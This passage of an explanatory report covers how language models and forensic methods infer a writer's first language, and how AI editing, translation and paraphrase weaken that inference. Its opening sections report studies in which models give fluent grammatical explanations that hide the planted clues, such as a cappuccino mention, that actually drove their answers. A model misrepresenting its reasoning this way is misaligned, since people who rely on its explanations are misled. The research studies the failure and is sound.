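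In one case, Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified a Spanish speaker. After the team added the line about cappuccino, it answered "Italian" and presented this as a conclusion from the reasons it had just listed. Someone who saw only the second response would find a linguistic argument for Italian and no sign that the cappuccino line had influenced the answer.

Many of the explanations Zhang and Salle collected from GPT-4 seem reasonable. One attributed "advantages of to make analogies" to Spanish, which does use an infinitive after a preposition where English uses "making". Another linked "being on the risk" to the Spanish *estar en riesgo*.

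Other explanations gave a good example but a wrong rule. GPT-4 rightly connected "Is important understand" with the Italian *È importante capire*, but explained the error by saying that Italian doesn't use auxiliary verbs as English does. Italian does have auxiliary verbs, and the writer omitted "it" because Italian can leave out the subject. In an essay by an Arabic speaker, GPT-4 attributed the misspelling "medecin" to English sounds that Arabic lacks. The spelling might instead come from *médecin*, the French word for "doctor", since many Arabic speakers in North Africa learn French at school.

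Some of GPT-4's explanations were wrong. It cited "my fist job" as evidence of Spanish because Spanish adjectives usually follow the noun, but "fist" is an obvious typing error for "first" and is in the normal English position. It explained "affort" for "effort" as a confusion of *v* and *f*, though the only wrong letter is a vowel. In a German speaker's essay, it listed "interest" and "horizon" as misspellings and gave the same spellings as corrections. Zhang and Salle didn't measure how common such mistakes are, which they note would require a study with human experts.

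The explanation that Uluslu and Schneider reproduce for a masked essay has similar problems. Llama 3.1 70B identified the writer's native language as German and gave missing articles as one reason, but its first example, "i think it is an J N", contains the article "an". It also cited German word order, but its example, "when i think about all this", follows English word order. German would put the verb at the end of that clause.

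Most of these explanations mention real features of the suspected language. Uluslu and Schneider found that the features cited for German speakers, such as frequent use of "one" modeled on the German *man*, agree with published research on learners. They suggest that the model may be recalling what the literature associates with German speakers and then looking for matching phrases. That would account for explanations that pair a correct general statement with an example that doesn't fit.

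*Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a related task, in which models answered questions about a language's grammar from sample sentences and translations. The models reached their best performance with a handful of sentences, and the sentence-translation pairs they cited did not have to match. The study concludes that the text worked more as a cue than as evidence to analyse.

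Zhang and Salle asked GPT-4 to name the language before giving its reasoning, so the written reasoning could not have contributed to the answer. Asking for the reasoning first removes this problem but doesn't make the explanation faithful, as the cappuccino example shows.

The models in these studies answered without a long reasoning stage. Newer reasoning models write out a trace, often hidden from the user, before giving a visible answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that reasoning models are more faithful than other models but far from perfect.

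*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic subjects, with added hints that pointed to a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time for the least faithful model and 89.9% for the most faithful. A simpler keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the visible answers. Although the study did not test NLI, its results suggest that a user who reads only the final explanation will miss many of the cues that affected the answer.

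### How an investigator can check an explanation

An investigator who receives a fluent list of grammatical reasons should check each one. The simplest check is whether the quoted words appear in the text and contain the error described. This check would have exposed "an J N" and "interest". A speaker of the suspected language can then say whether the supposed rule is real. The investigator can also ask which other first languages would produce the same mistake.

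Even if every claim passes, the list only shows that the text is compatible with the language named. Uluslu and Schneider warn that people can select and present such findings to support or oppose almost any theory about an author. An investigator can test for this by asking the model to argue for a second language. If the case for Polish is as convincing as the case for Russian, the explanation is not a reason to prefer either. Such explanations are also a problem for courts, because judges want to examine the reasoning behind an expert's conclusion, and the model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

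Changing the text is a better test of what influenced the answer. If an email mentions Madrid, the investigator can replace it with Milan, leave everything else alone and ask again. If the answer changes from Spanish to Italian, it depended on the city. An unchanged answer is more reassuring, but another reference to Spain may still be responsible, so it makes sense to remove whole sentences about the writer's life as well. The investigator can also test the reasons in the model's explanation. If the model cites "being on the risk", the investigator can correct the phrase and see whether the answer changes.

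Prefix scoring makes part of this easier, because an investigator can see how much a word such as "Madrid" contributed to the difference between two languages' scores without relying on the model's description of its own reasoning. The scores don't show why a word favours one language, and a remark about siestas would probably raise the score for Spanish here too. There appear to be no published tests of prefix scoring with false clues.

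## Text that has been edited, translated or disguised

A writer's first language shows only in words the writer chose, and many people now let software change their words before anyone else reads them. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that more than a billion people use language models each week, most often for help with writing. Non-native speakers have an extra reason to seek this help, and Utami and Sasano cite research that found significantly more AI-assisted academic writing among them than among native speakers.

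How well editing software hides a writer's native language depends on how much it changes the text. A minimal edit fixes only errors, a fluency edit also smooths the phrasing, and a paraphrase rewrites the text.

### Five versions of 450 essays

In May 2026, Uluslu and colleagues published the most direct test of this. They compared each of the 450 Write & Improve essays, written by speakers of nine languages, with four edited versions. Human experts had made minimal edits for the corpus, and a specialised correction program made a second set. The other two versions came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that stood in for an everyday AI assistant. For one, the team asked it to fix the grammar, without limiting how much it could change. For the other, they asked it to rewrite the original so that it sounded natural but kept its meaning and tone.

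GPT-4o then chose the writer's first language from the nine candidates and "Other", with names masked. Qwen3.6-Plus repeated the test. In the table, "word changes" is the number of changes per 100 words between each version and the human correction, and "confidence" is the average probability GPT-4o gave its answer.

| Version | Word changes | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | Qwen3.6-Plus accuracy |
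|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.0 | 88.9% | 92.4% | 75.6% |
| Human minimal edit | – | 85.1% | 86.9% | 65.6% |
| Automatic minimal edit | 9.7 | 84.2% | 88.3% | 65.8% |
| Free correction by AI assistant | 26.3 | 64.9% | 73.5% | 44.0% |
| Paraphrase by AI assistant | 54.2 | 28.7% | 56.4% | 25.3% |

GPT-4o correctly identified the writer's native language in 383 essays after human experts had removed the errors, compared with 400 before. Qwen3.6-Plus got 45 fewer right after the same edits, so it seems to depend more on mistakes. Running a text through a strict grammar checker therefore does little to stop a good model from identifying the writer's native language.

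The free correction lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 20 more points, even though the request was only for better grammar. AI assistants tend to smooth the phrasing as well unless told not to. The paraphrase reduced accuracy to 28.7%, still well above the 11% expected from guessing.

These numbers measure what two models could recover, and the texts may contain more evidence. Prefix scoring was somewhat more accurate than GPT-4o on the unedited essays, but Uluslu and colleagues did not report its results on the edited ones. The experiment applied each edit once to a whole essay. Real users accept some suggestions, reject others and add new sentences, so results for their texts would probably fall between the rows of the table.

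### One sentence at each stage

The Hindi speaker's sentence about "the way how to learn english" comes from one of these essays. The next table tracks two parts of that sentence.

| Version | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Original | searches the way how to learn english | most of learners searches online method |
| Minimal edit, human or automatic | searches for the way to learn English | most learners search for an online method |
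| Free correction | searches for ways to learn English | most learners look for online methods |
| Paraphrase | seeks ways to improve their skills | most turn to online methods |

The minimal edits fix the verb agreement, add the missing article and prepositions, and remove "how". They keep the slightly odd "the way", where most native speakers would write "ways" or "a way". The free correction also changes "the way" and leaves almost nothing in this sentence that suggests Hindi.

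GPT-4o still answered "Hindi" for the freely corrected essay, probably because other traces remained. The assistant had kept the repeated opening "As we know" and the phrase "to live well in this world", which may be a literal translation. The paraphrase replaced that phrase with "navigating the world effectively" and cut one "As we know", and GPT-4o then answered "Chinese" with low confidence.

### Academic abstracts before and after ChatGPT

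Utami and Sasano looked for a similar loss in published writing. They tested their fine-tuned models on 1,200 abstracts of computational linguistics papers, 50 for each of eight language groups in each of three periods. Qwen3-14B correctly identified the group for 72.8% of abstracts published up to 2015, 65.0% of those from 2016 to 2022, and 63.3% of those from 2023 to 2025.

Most of the decline therefore came before ChatGPT could have had much effect. The second drop was about seven abstracts out of 400, which could easily be chance. Google's Gemma 3 showed the same pattern, with 71.8%, 62.8% and 59.0%. Utami and Sasano link the earlier drop to neural machine translation, which Google introduced in 2016, but they don't know which authors used it.

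The change in scores also varied widely by native language. Qwen3-14B's F1 score for Japanese speakers fell from 75.8 to 46.2 over the three periods, while its score for Chinese speakers hardly changed, from 87.6 to 86.9. Chinese researchers may rely more on Chinese AI models, which could change English differently, but Utami and Sasano call this speculative.

The main weakness is the labels, which are based on names and institutions instead of recorded first languages. Utami and Sasano checked them by hand and judged almost all of them correct. Wrong labels would lower accuracy in every period, but they could cause a decline only if they became more common over time, for example because more researchers had grown up abroad. Changes in research topics could also have caused the decline, since the training abstracts stop in 2021 and a classifier may partly learn which subjects are popular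 in which country.

A rewriting experiment avoids some of these problems because the authors and topics stay the same. When GPT-4o revised the abstracts, under instructions ranging from proofreading to a full rewrite, Qwen3-14B's average accuracy fell to 47.5% on the oldest abstracts and 42.8% on the newest. Both drops are much larger than the historical decline. Utami and Sasano treat these drops as an upper limit because many authors use AI for only a few sentences or not at all.

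### Where the wrong answers go

When paraphrasing removed the evidence, a model could answer "Other". GPT-4o did this more often after the paraphrase, but it also kept defaulting to "Spanish", as Qwen3.6-Plus did to "Chinese". Such defaults inflate a model's measured accuracy for the language it favours. GPT-4o still correctly classified about 48% of the Spanish speakers' paraphrased essays, partly because "Spanish" was its usual guess. It also correctly classified about 46% of the Hindi speakers' essays and 40% of the Chinese speakers', perhaps because some real traces survived. Its average for the other six languages was only about 21%.

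GPT-4o was overconfident on the paraphrased essays. It gave its answers an average probability of 56.4%, about twice the share that were right. On the original essays, its confidence was close to its actual accuracy.

On the academic abstracts, the models fell back on a different answer, "Korean". Only 50 of the 400 abstracts from 2023 to 2025 came from the Korean group, but by Utami and Sasano's precision and recall figures, each fine-tuned model answered "Korean" about 106 times, and more than half of those answers were wrong. After GPT-4o rewrote the same abstracts, Gemma 3 labelled roughly 220 of them Korean.

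These errors can harm people who had no part in writing a text. Suppose a Turkish speaker has a chatbot rewrite an anonymous complaint about their employer. The employer asks GPT-4o for the writer's first language, gets "Spanish" and suspects the only Spanish speaker in the office. If many employers use the same model, false suspicion will keep falling on Spanish speakers, whereas random errors would spread it across groups.

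Using a second model helps only sometimes. If one model's output is "Spanish" and the other's is "Chinese", the disagreement is a useful warning. But the two models that overused "Korean" would often have agreed, probably because they had learned from the same abstracts.

### Machine translation

Some people write in their first language and use software to translate the text into English. The translation won't contain their own learner's errors, but it may carry traces of the original.

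*On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation* (Murauer, Tschuggnall and Specht, 2021) describes a classifier trained to recognise the source language of text translated into English by Google's or Microsoft's software. The classifier used letter sequences to choose between nine source languages and untranslated English. For texts of up to 50 words, it was right 44% of the time on Microsoft's translations and 34% on Google's, compared with 10% for guessing. Above 1,000 words, its accuracy was over 99%.

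That last figure probably overstates the risk to someone who uses a translator today. Murauer and colleagues built their documents from random sentences in news, web pages and Wikipedia, where names and subjects can reveal the country. They also trained and tested on output from the same translation service. They expected accuracy to fall as translation improved, and the systems they used are now more than five years old.

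More recent translation software still leaves a trace. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier trained without any machine translation recognised machine-translated English as translated with 90% accuracy. Detecting a translation suggests that the author wasn't comfortable writing in English, but it doesn't reveal the source language.

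### Paraphrase for privacy

Research on deliberate disguise has mostly measured whether software can still identify the author, so its results apply only indirectly to inferring a writer's native language. In *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, Wang (2023) gives the example of an anonymous review of a games company by one of its employees, simulated with texts by 17 other people. A simple classifier ranked the true author first, but only third after software had translated the text into German and back.

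Larger tests of this trick have had mixed results. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), a survey, describes a 2009 study that found it gave insufficient protection and another in which translation made every identification system less successful. Repeating the translation made little further difference in either study.

Language models can rewrite a text more thoroughly. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used a small Llama model to describe a person's habits of vocabulary, tone, punctuation and sentence length, then rewrite that person's texts to suppress them. This lowered the F1 score of a program that identified the author from 66.5 to 26.0 on posts by ten bloggers and from 76.8 to 20.8 on reviews by nine people. Paraphrasing without the style description lowered it to 36.6 and 29.4. An opponent who knew the method and retrained on rewritten reviews still reached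 an F1 score of 35.

AI rewriting does less to hide other personal traits. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers could still infer age, gender, politics, personality, empathy and moral values after AI models had polished or rewritten texts. F1 scores fell by about 6 points on average but stayed above chance. The errors again leaned towards particular groups, such as older, male and Democratic writers, so rewriting can give writers a false profile as well as hide the true one.

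### Costs in meaning and voice

A blogger in Khan and colleagues' data wrote about reading "an interesting article on human stupidity". In the rewritten post, this became "an intriguing piece about human behavior patterns", which hides the blogger's style but also removes the joke. In Wang's example, translation into German and back turned "one of a kind product" into the meaningless "an asing product".

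AI models can change what a text claims even when asked for only light edits. Abdulhai and colleagues gave models 86 student essays from 2021, along with an expert's comments, and found significant changes of meaning when they asked only for grammar edits. One student had argued that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Anthropic's Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which supports the opposite conclusion.

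The same team had 100 native English speakers write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on an AI model produced nearly 70% more essays that took no side, and were significantly more likely to say the essay wasn't in their own voice. For non-native writers, AI may also change the cultural style of the text. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment with 118 Indian and American participants, in which AI suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles and saved them less effort than they saved the Americans.

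### Imitating another first language

A writer could also try to suggest the wrong first language. The Shadow Brokers, who leaked stolen American hacking tools, apparently faked errors by hand to do this. Language models could make it easier, since they have learned what typical mistakes look like.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?*, asked several models to answer interview questions as English learners with one of seven first languages would. The answers reproduced patterns found in real learners' speech, such as the influence of Japanese, Korean and Mandarin on tense and of Urdu on which nouns and verbs are used together. *Dango* (2026), a study of how Japanese speakers learn English, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 modelled the influence of Japanese well.

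Misspellings are easy to overdo when imitating a learner's English. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), a model imitated a Polish beginner with "Translejt de following lajn". A real learner who knows the word "following" has probably also seen "line" written down, so a forensic linguist might find the mixture of correct and phonetic spellings suspicious.

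None of these studies tested whether the imitations would fool an NLI system or a human expert. Some would probably fool a system, since Uluslu and colleagues could change a model's answer just by planting a name or stereotype. To produce a convincing fake, the writer must make the right mistakes at believable rates over many messages and keep out traces of their real first language.

### Detecting the disguise

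Older disguises were fairly easy to spot. In *A Girl Has A Name*, Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020) tested three programs that hid an author's style by swapping words or applying fixed rules. The results read less smoothly than human writing, and the best detector recognised them with an average F1 of 87. Modern language models write smoothly, so this cue is probably much weaker now. Khan and colleagues' rewritten blog posts scored almost the same as the originals on a common measure of fluency.

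Newer detectors look for signs of AI editing. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tested one called EditLens on human texts and AI-edited versions of them. Given one random text of each kind, EditLens scored the edited one higher 97% of the time. A classifier using 14 simple features, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary, did so 80% of the time.

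EditLens caught 91% of the AI-edited texts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones. At these rates, on a hypothetical forum where 100 of 1,000 posts are AI-edited, it would flag 91 of the AI-edited posts and 45 of the other 900, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

Heavier edits make NLI less accurate, but they are also easier to detect. A high EditLens score would be a good reason to distrust a model's prediction of "Spanish". *MixDetect* (2026) estimates the amount of AI editing word by word. An analyst might use it to find passages that still contain the writer's own English and apply NLI to those, though there seem to be no published tests of this.

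Detecting an edit doesn't reveal why someone made it. Most people who use an AI assistant want better English, and some tools can't distinguish light help from text that AI wrote. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), the detector GPTZero labelled 64.7% of human texts as AI-written after one model had made extremely minor edits to them. Detectors can also flag text written without AI. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* reports that several tools from 2023 misclassified a large proportion of Chinese students' TOEFL essays but rarely misclassified writing by native speakers. An investigator who treats a flag as a sign of guilt would therefore disadvantage non-native writers in particular.

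### Protection for writers and loss of evidence

AI editing can protect both whistleblowers and blackmailers. Sourati and colleagues call the lost cues "double-edged" because losing them makes surveillance and discrimination harder but also removes information with legitimate uses. Wang accepts that people can abuse anonymity but thinks the concern should not be overstated, because much of the research on writing style already serves forensic purposes.

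Writing assistants give ordinary writers some protection, but it is unreliable. Most writers never asked for it, and how much they get depends on which editing option they chose. Someone who only corrects errors may wrongly believe that their background no longer shows. Posts written before they used an assistant also remain online, and editing new text achieves little if an opponent can link it to those posts.

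Offenders can deliberately use the same tools to disguise their first language, and a careful one can probably defeat the NLI methods tested so far. This is a limited loss for investigators, because a first language was only ever a lead. They can also collect more messages in a single case, and an offender who negotiates for days may send some unedited in a hurry. If the offender used a commercial assistant, the provider may have kept the unedited text.

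Someone who profiles a million strangers can't give each of them as much attention as an investigator can give a suspect. AI editing therefore probably interferes more with mass profiling than with a serious investigation, so the argument that it protects privacy is stronger than the argument that it hinders investigators. But this is true only if the profilers notice that their results have become unreliable. Otherwise they will still label the edited texts, and many of those labels will be wrong.

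## From a model's guess to forensic evidence

Investigators can use a guess about a writer's first language even if it is fairly likely to be wrong, as long as they can check it. An expert witness needs to know how often the method fails and how strongly the text supports the conclusion. Perkins (2014), in *Linguistic identifiers of L1 Persian speakers writing in English*, treats the degree of certainty required as the main difference between supporting an investigation and testifying in court. She developed her method for investigations and wrote that she did not intend it as evidence. She also cites the linguist Tim Grant, her thesis supervisor, who doubts that language profiles will ever meet the standard for evidence. In her casework, native language analysis was usually one part of a wider profile of the writer.

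### Two documented cases

Perkins describes a case in which someone sent threatening letters inside a German company. Their contents suggested that an employee had written them, and the first suspect was a native German speaker. The German was very fluent, but the linguist Hannes Kniffka noticed strange mistakes with umlauts, awkward word combinations and misused proverbs. He concluded that the writer had probably learned German as a second language. The company had two such employees, one French and one American. Police watched both and caught the American writing another letter.

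Kniffka's conclusion was a good lead because it left only two people to watch. The proof came from catching the American with the new letter.

The other case did reach a court. In 1988 a South African chain store received ten letters threatening to poison its food unless it paid about $500,000. Police arranged a fake payment but lost track of it, and they later suspected a doctor who lived next to the drop site. He had German and English parents and had spent most of his life in Romania, but he gave Polish as his first language. The defence hired a professor of English, who analysed the errors in the letters and thought the doctor was unlikely to have written them. The linguist Hubbard, working for the prosecution, criticised this analysis and presented his own analyses of style and errors. The court convicted the doctor.

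Hubbard had to judge whether one particular man had written the letters, which is closer to attribution than to profiling. The two experts both analysed errors but disagreed, and the verdict doesn't show how much weight the court gave to either. Few cases of this kind are public, and experts have little reason to publish their failures, so these two successes are a poor guide to how often the method works.

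### How Perkins's method works

Perkins wanted a method that a human analyst could apply to ordinary online writing and then explain. She collected English blogs by 25 self-described native Persian speakers and 25 self-described native English speakers, and marked everything a native English speaker would be unlikely to write. For example, "I experienced problems with bathroom" lacks an article, and "I am back to uni now" has an unusual preposition.

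This produced more than 300 features, which she grouped into 29 types, such as missing articles and unusual verb choices. She counted each type per 2,000 words so that she could compare bloggers who had written different amounts.

Perkins then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two groups something belongs to:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \cdots$$

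Here $p$ is the probability that the blogger belongs to the Persian group, $x_1$ is the count of the first type of feature, $b_1$ is its weight, and the constant $b_0$ is the intercept. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a reader must convert it before interpreting it as "so many times more likely".

With all 29 types, the model classified all 50 bloggers correctly. Perkins saw this as a warning that the model fitted these particular bloggers too closely, so she reduced it to ten types. The smaller model classified 46 of the 50 correctly, or 92%.

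In a second study, she tested whether the method detected Persian or just non-native English. She compared the same Persian speakers with five speakers of Azeri and five of Pashto, two other languages from the region. A model with 12 types classified 29 of the 35 writers correctly, or 82.9%. That is a modest improvement on answering "Persian" every time, which would have been right for 71.4%. The model correctly classified only six of the ten Azeri and Pashto speakers.

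In a third study, nine people wrote a text while pretending to be native Persian speakers. The model misclassified three of them as native speakers. *The Application of Forensic Linguistics in Cyber Crime Investigations* describes the method as not easily confused by disguise, which seems too optimistic given this result.

All these percentages come from the writers Perkins used to choose the features and set the weights, so they don't show how well the models would classify new writers. She was also the only person who marked the texts, and she must often have known which group a blogger was in, since "Iran" was among the 40 most frequent words in the Persian speakers' blogs. Perkins and Grant (2018) state in *Native language influence detection for forensic authorship analysis* that their work on such models is "not a statistical validation study".

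The studies still have an advantage over most NLI research because they use text that people wrote for ordinary readers, and because they cover Persian, which is missing from the usual tests.

### An error in the worked example

To demonstrate the method, Perkins applied it to 103 words from another blog, by a self-described native Persian speaker studying law in Iran. She found three unusual verb choices, two badly formed verbs (such as "I studying") and one unnecessary word, "site" in "I will update this blog site often". She multiplied each count by its weight in the first model and added the results:

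$$3 \times 1.727 + 2 \times (-1.058) + 1 \times 26.623 = 29.688$$

Perkins concluded that the blogger was 29.688 times more likely to be a native speaker of Persian than of English. The accepted manuscript of *The Application of Forensic Linguistics in Cyber Crime Investigations* repeats the calculation and calls the result moderate evidence.

This is a mistake, because the sum is part of a log-odds. The sum also leaves out the constant, which is −2.548 according to the thesis. Adding it gives log-odds of 27.14, so the odds are $e^{27.14}$, or about 600 billion to one. The mistake is plainer in the second model, where Perkins first reads a sum of −2.238 as "−2.238 times more likely" to be a speaker of Azeri or Pashto, even though a ratio of two probabilities can't be negative.

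Odds of 600 billion to one aren't believable either, and they depend almost entirely on the word "site". Its feature type has a weight of 26.623 with a standard error, a measure of uncertainty, of 10,080, so the data provide almost no information about what the weight should be. The Wald value, which is the weight divided by its standard error and then squared, rounds to zero. Five of the ten weights in the model have this problem.

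The usual cause is too little data. If a feature occurs in only a few blogs, all by Persian speakers, a larger weight always fits the data slightly better, so there is no best value. The software stopped after 20 attempts and reported that it could not find final values for the weights.

Without "site", the sum including the constant is 0.517, which corresponds to odds of about 1.7 to 1 in favour of Persian. This figure is rough because the other weights would change if Perkins refitted the model without that feature. But it shows that the model's apparent certainty came mostly from one unnecessary word.

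The example also uses the wrong scale, because Perkins fitted the model to counts per 2,000 words but entered the raw counts from 103 words. Converting them multiplies each count by about 19, and the odds become a number with about 250 digits. The model can't produce a usable figure for this text on either scale.

The example therefore doesn't support the article's claim that the method can be useful with very short texts, though the blogger's English may still contain traces of Persian.

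### The base-rate problem

Determining how likely a writer is to have a particular first language requires both a correct calculation of the evidence and the base rate, the share of possible writers who have that language.

Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts, and 1% of them belong to native speakers of the language an investigator is looking for. A system detects 90% of these speakers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

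| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers of the language | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 flagged accounts, or 31%, belong to speakers of the language. A false alarm rate of 2% does not make each flag 98% certain, because it is the share of non-speakers' accounts that get flagged rather than the share of flags that are wrong.

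The same calculation is simpler with odds. A flag is 45 times as likely for a speaker of the language as for anyone else (90% divided by 2%), so its likelihood ratio is 45. Before the test, the odds that an account belongs to a speaker are 1 to 99:

$$\text{odds after the test} = 45 \times \frac{1}{99} \approx 0.45$$

Odds of 0.45 to 1 equal a probability of 31%. In a company with 20 employees, two of whom speak the language, the same flag would give odds of 5 to 1, or 83%. This is one reason a lead like Kniffka's can be useful when there are few possible writers.

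The flags on the forum could still be a good lead. If the writer is a native speaker of the language, there is a 90% chance that their account is among the 288, and checking 288 accounts is much less work than checking 10,000. Whether using the flags this way is acceptable depends on what the investigator does next, because reading the public posts of 198 wrongly flagged people harms them much less than seizing their computers.

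For 90% of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Demonstrating such a low rate takes a large test. A system that made no false alarms in 3,000 texts by speakers of other languages could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 0.1%. TOEFL11's test set has only 1,000 such texts for any one target language.

In real cases, the base rate is often unknown. The relevant group is the people who could have written the text, and their mix of first languages may differ from that of the wider population. Perkins discusses a Canadian case in which someone sent threatening emails to judges, police officers and private citizens. The main suspect, who had a Persian and Italian background, denied writing them. She points out that such a suspect probably has people around him with a similar background. Traces of Persian in the emails would fit them too, so the finding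 would be weaker evidence against him than one would infer from the share of Persian speakers in Canada.

### When a score can count as a likelihood ratio

Because an expert usually doesn't know the base rate, forensic scientists often recommend reporting only the likelihood ratio. An expert might say that a text is 15 times as probable if the writer's first language is Turkish as if it is Spanish. The writer would be 15 times as likely to be a native Turkish speaker as a native Spanish speaker only if both languages were equally common among the possible writers.

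Prefix scoring seems to provide such a ratio directly, since it measures how probable a text is under each candidate language. Uluslu and colleagues describe the difference between two languages' scores as an approximation of the logarithm of this ratio. If Turkish scores 2.7 higher than Spanish, the nominal ratio is $e^{2.7}$, or about 15. But they tested only how often the correct language scored highest, not whether the size of the difference reliably measures the strength of the evidence.

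There are good reasons to doubt that it is. The probabilities are a language model's predictions given a sentence about Turkish or Spanish learners, and those predictions may be wrong. Small errors also add up over a text. In an essay of 350 tokens, a bias of less than 0.008 per token in favour of Turkish would produce a difference of 2.7. The topic or the wording of the prefix could cause a bias of that size.

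A method is calibrated if its ratios match the frequencies found in practice. A ratio of 15 should occur 15 times as often in texts by Turkish speakers as in texts by Spanish speakers. To check this, an analyst needs many texts by both groups that resemble the text in the case. Suppose a score difference close to 2.7, which the method converts to a ratio of 15, occurs in 60 of 1,000 texts by Turkish speakers and 20 of 1,000 by Spanish speakers. The evidence then favours Turkish by a factor of 3, so the analyst should report 3 instead of 15.

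Few texts will have a difference of exactly 2.7, so analysts usually fit a curve to all the scores. A common choice is logistic regression, the method Perkins used, but with the score difference $s$ as the only feature:

$$\ln \mathrm{LR} = a + b\,s$$

If each group has the same number of texts, we can read the result as a likelihood ratio. In this example, $a = 0$ and $b = 0.4$ would turn a difference of 2.7 into a ratio of about 2.9. Estimating $a$ and $b$ from 2,000 texts is far more reliable than estimating 11 numbers from 50 bloggers.

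A standard measure of the quality of such ratios is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

$$C_{\mathrm{llr}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{i=1}^{N_A}\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{\mathrm{LR}_i}\right) + \frac{1}{N_B}\sum_{j=1}^{N_B}\log_2\left(1+\mathrm{LR}_j\right)\right]$$

The first sum covers $N_A$ texts by Turkish speakers and the second covers $N_B$ texts by Spanish speakers. A system that always reports a ratio of 1 gives no information and scores 1. Lower scores are better. Unlike accuracy, which counts every error equally, this measure penalises confident mistakes more heavily. If the writer is a Spanish speaker, a ratio of 15 in favour of Turkish adds 4 to the second sum, while a ratio of 600 billion adds 39.

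Calibration can also fail when the texts change. GPT-4o, for example, was far more overconfident on the paraphrased essays than on the originals, so a calibration curve fitted to unedited essays would probably exaggerate the evidence in a text rewritten with a chatbot.

Even a calibrated ratio applies only to the two languages it compares. Turkish and Azeri are close enough that their speakers can understand each other, so evidence that favours Turkish over Spanish by a factor of 15 might not favour Turkish over Azeri at all. If the writer could be an Azeri speaker, the analyst has to include Azeri in the comparison.

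An analyst should therefore not report a difference of 2.7 as a likelihood ratio of 15 without first checking it on suitable texts. Without that check, the analyst can accurately say that the model gave the text 15 times as much probability with one prefix as with the other, which describes the model more than the writer.

### What a validation study would need

In *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison*, Ishihara, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) say that a test of a method must reflect the conditions of the case and use data relevant to it. They studied one such condition, a difference in topic, by comparing texts on subjects such as beauty products and films. Their work is about whether two texts have the same author, but the requirements apply equally well to NLI.

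None of the NLI tests so far would meet these requirements for a ransom note. A suitable test would need short, practical messages by people whose first languages are known, and it would have to cover every first language plausible in the case. Some of the writers should have used grammar checkers or chatbots. The analyst would also have to test the same model and prompt used on the note, which could be difficult if a company has since changed or withdrawn the model. For a method like Perkins's, several people should mark the same texts without knowing who wrote them, so that researchers can measure how often they agree.

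Repeating all this for every case would be impractical. Grant (2022), in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, favours validating a procedure for a particular kind of question instead of a whole system for every use. For NLI, one such question might be whether a chat message of at least 200 words is more likely to come from a Russian or a Persian speaker. Validating the procedure for this question would not justify using it on a 50-word message, or on one by a Ukrainian speaker.

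Forensic voice comparison shows that a field can make progress on this, although it may take decades. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) says that people have called for tests under casework conditions since the 1960s. It reports that a growing number of researchers and practitioners have used likelihood ratios since about 2000, and that the field has recently made substantial progress towards validation.

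### Expert evidence in the US and UK

Courts have long heard claims about writers' first languages. After Charles Lindbergh's baby was kidnapped in 1932, handwriting experts also used the language of the ransom notes to suggest that the writer was a native German speaker. Bruno Hauptmann, a German speaker, was convicted and executed, though many people still dispute the verdict. Perkins notes that such testimony might not meet today's requirements.

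Rule 702, which governs expert testimony in US federal courts, requires the side that calls an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. It must help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*, judges can also consider whether anyone has tested the method, its error rate, and whether experts in the field generally accept it.

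The UK has no single rule, because Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own courts. For England and Wales, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed a similar reliability test in 2011. Parliament did not enact it, but directions for the criminal courts now include many of the same considerations. Judges can ask about the quality of the data, the uncertainty of the result and whether the expert's methods follow established practice.

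NLI would currently struggle to meet either standard. A model's 96% accuracy on exam essays doesn't establish its error rate on extortion emails, which no one knows. Perkins's worked example would probably fail for a different reason, since even a sound statistical method must be applied correctly. A direct answer from a chatbot would be even weaker evidence, because the chatbot's stated reasons may be unrelated to how it reached the answer.

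Even reliable testimony about a writer's first language would rarely identify a suspect, because so many people share each language. It could be more useful to the defence, since strong evidence that the writer was a native Korean speaker would help a defendant who speaks only Spanish and English.

### Accuracy or explanation

NLI methods that are easier to explain tend to be less accurate. Uluslu, Kew and colleagues' procedure with separate analysts, for example, was less accurate on ordinary essays than a direct question, but much harder to mislead.

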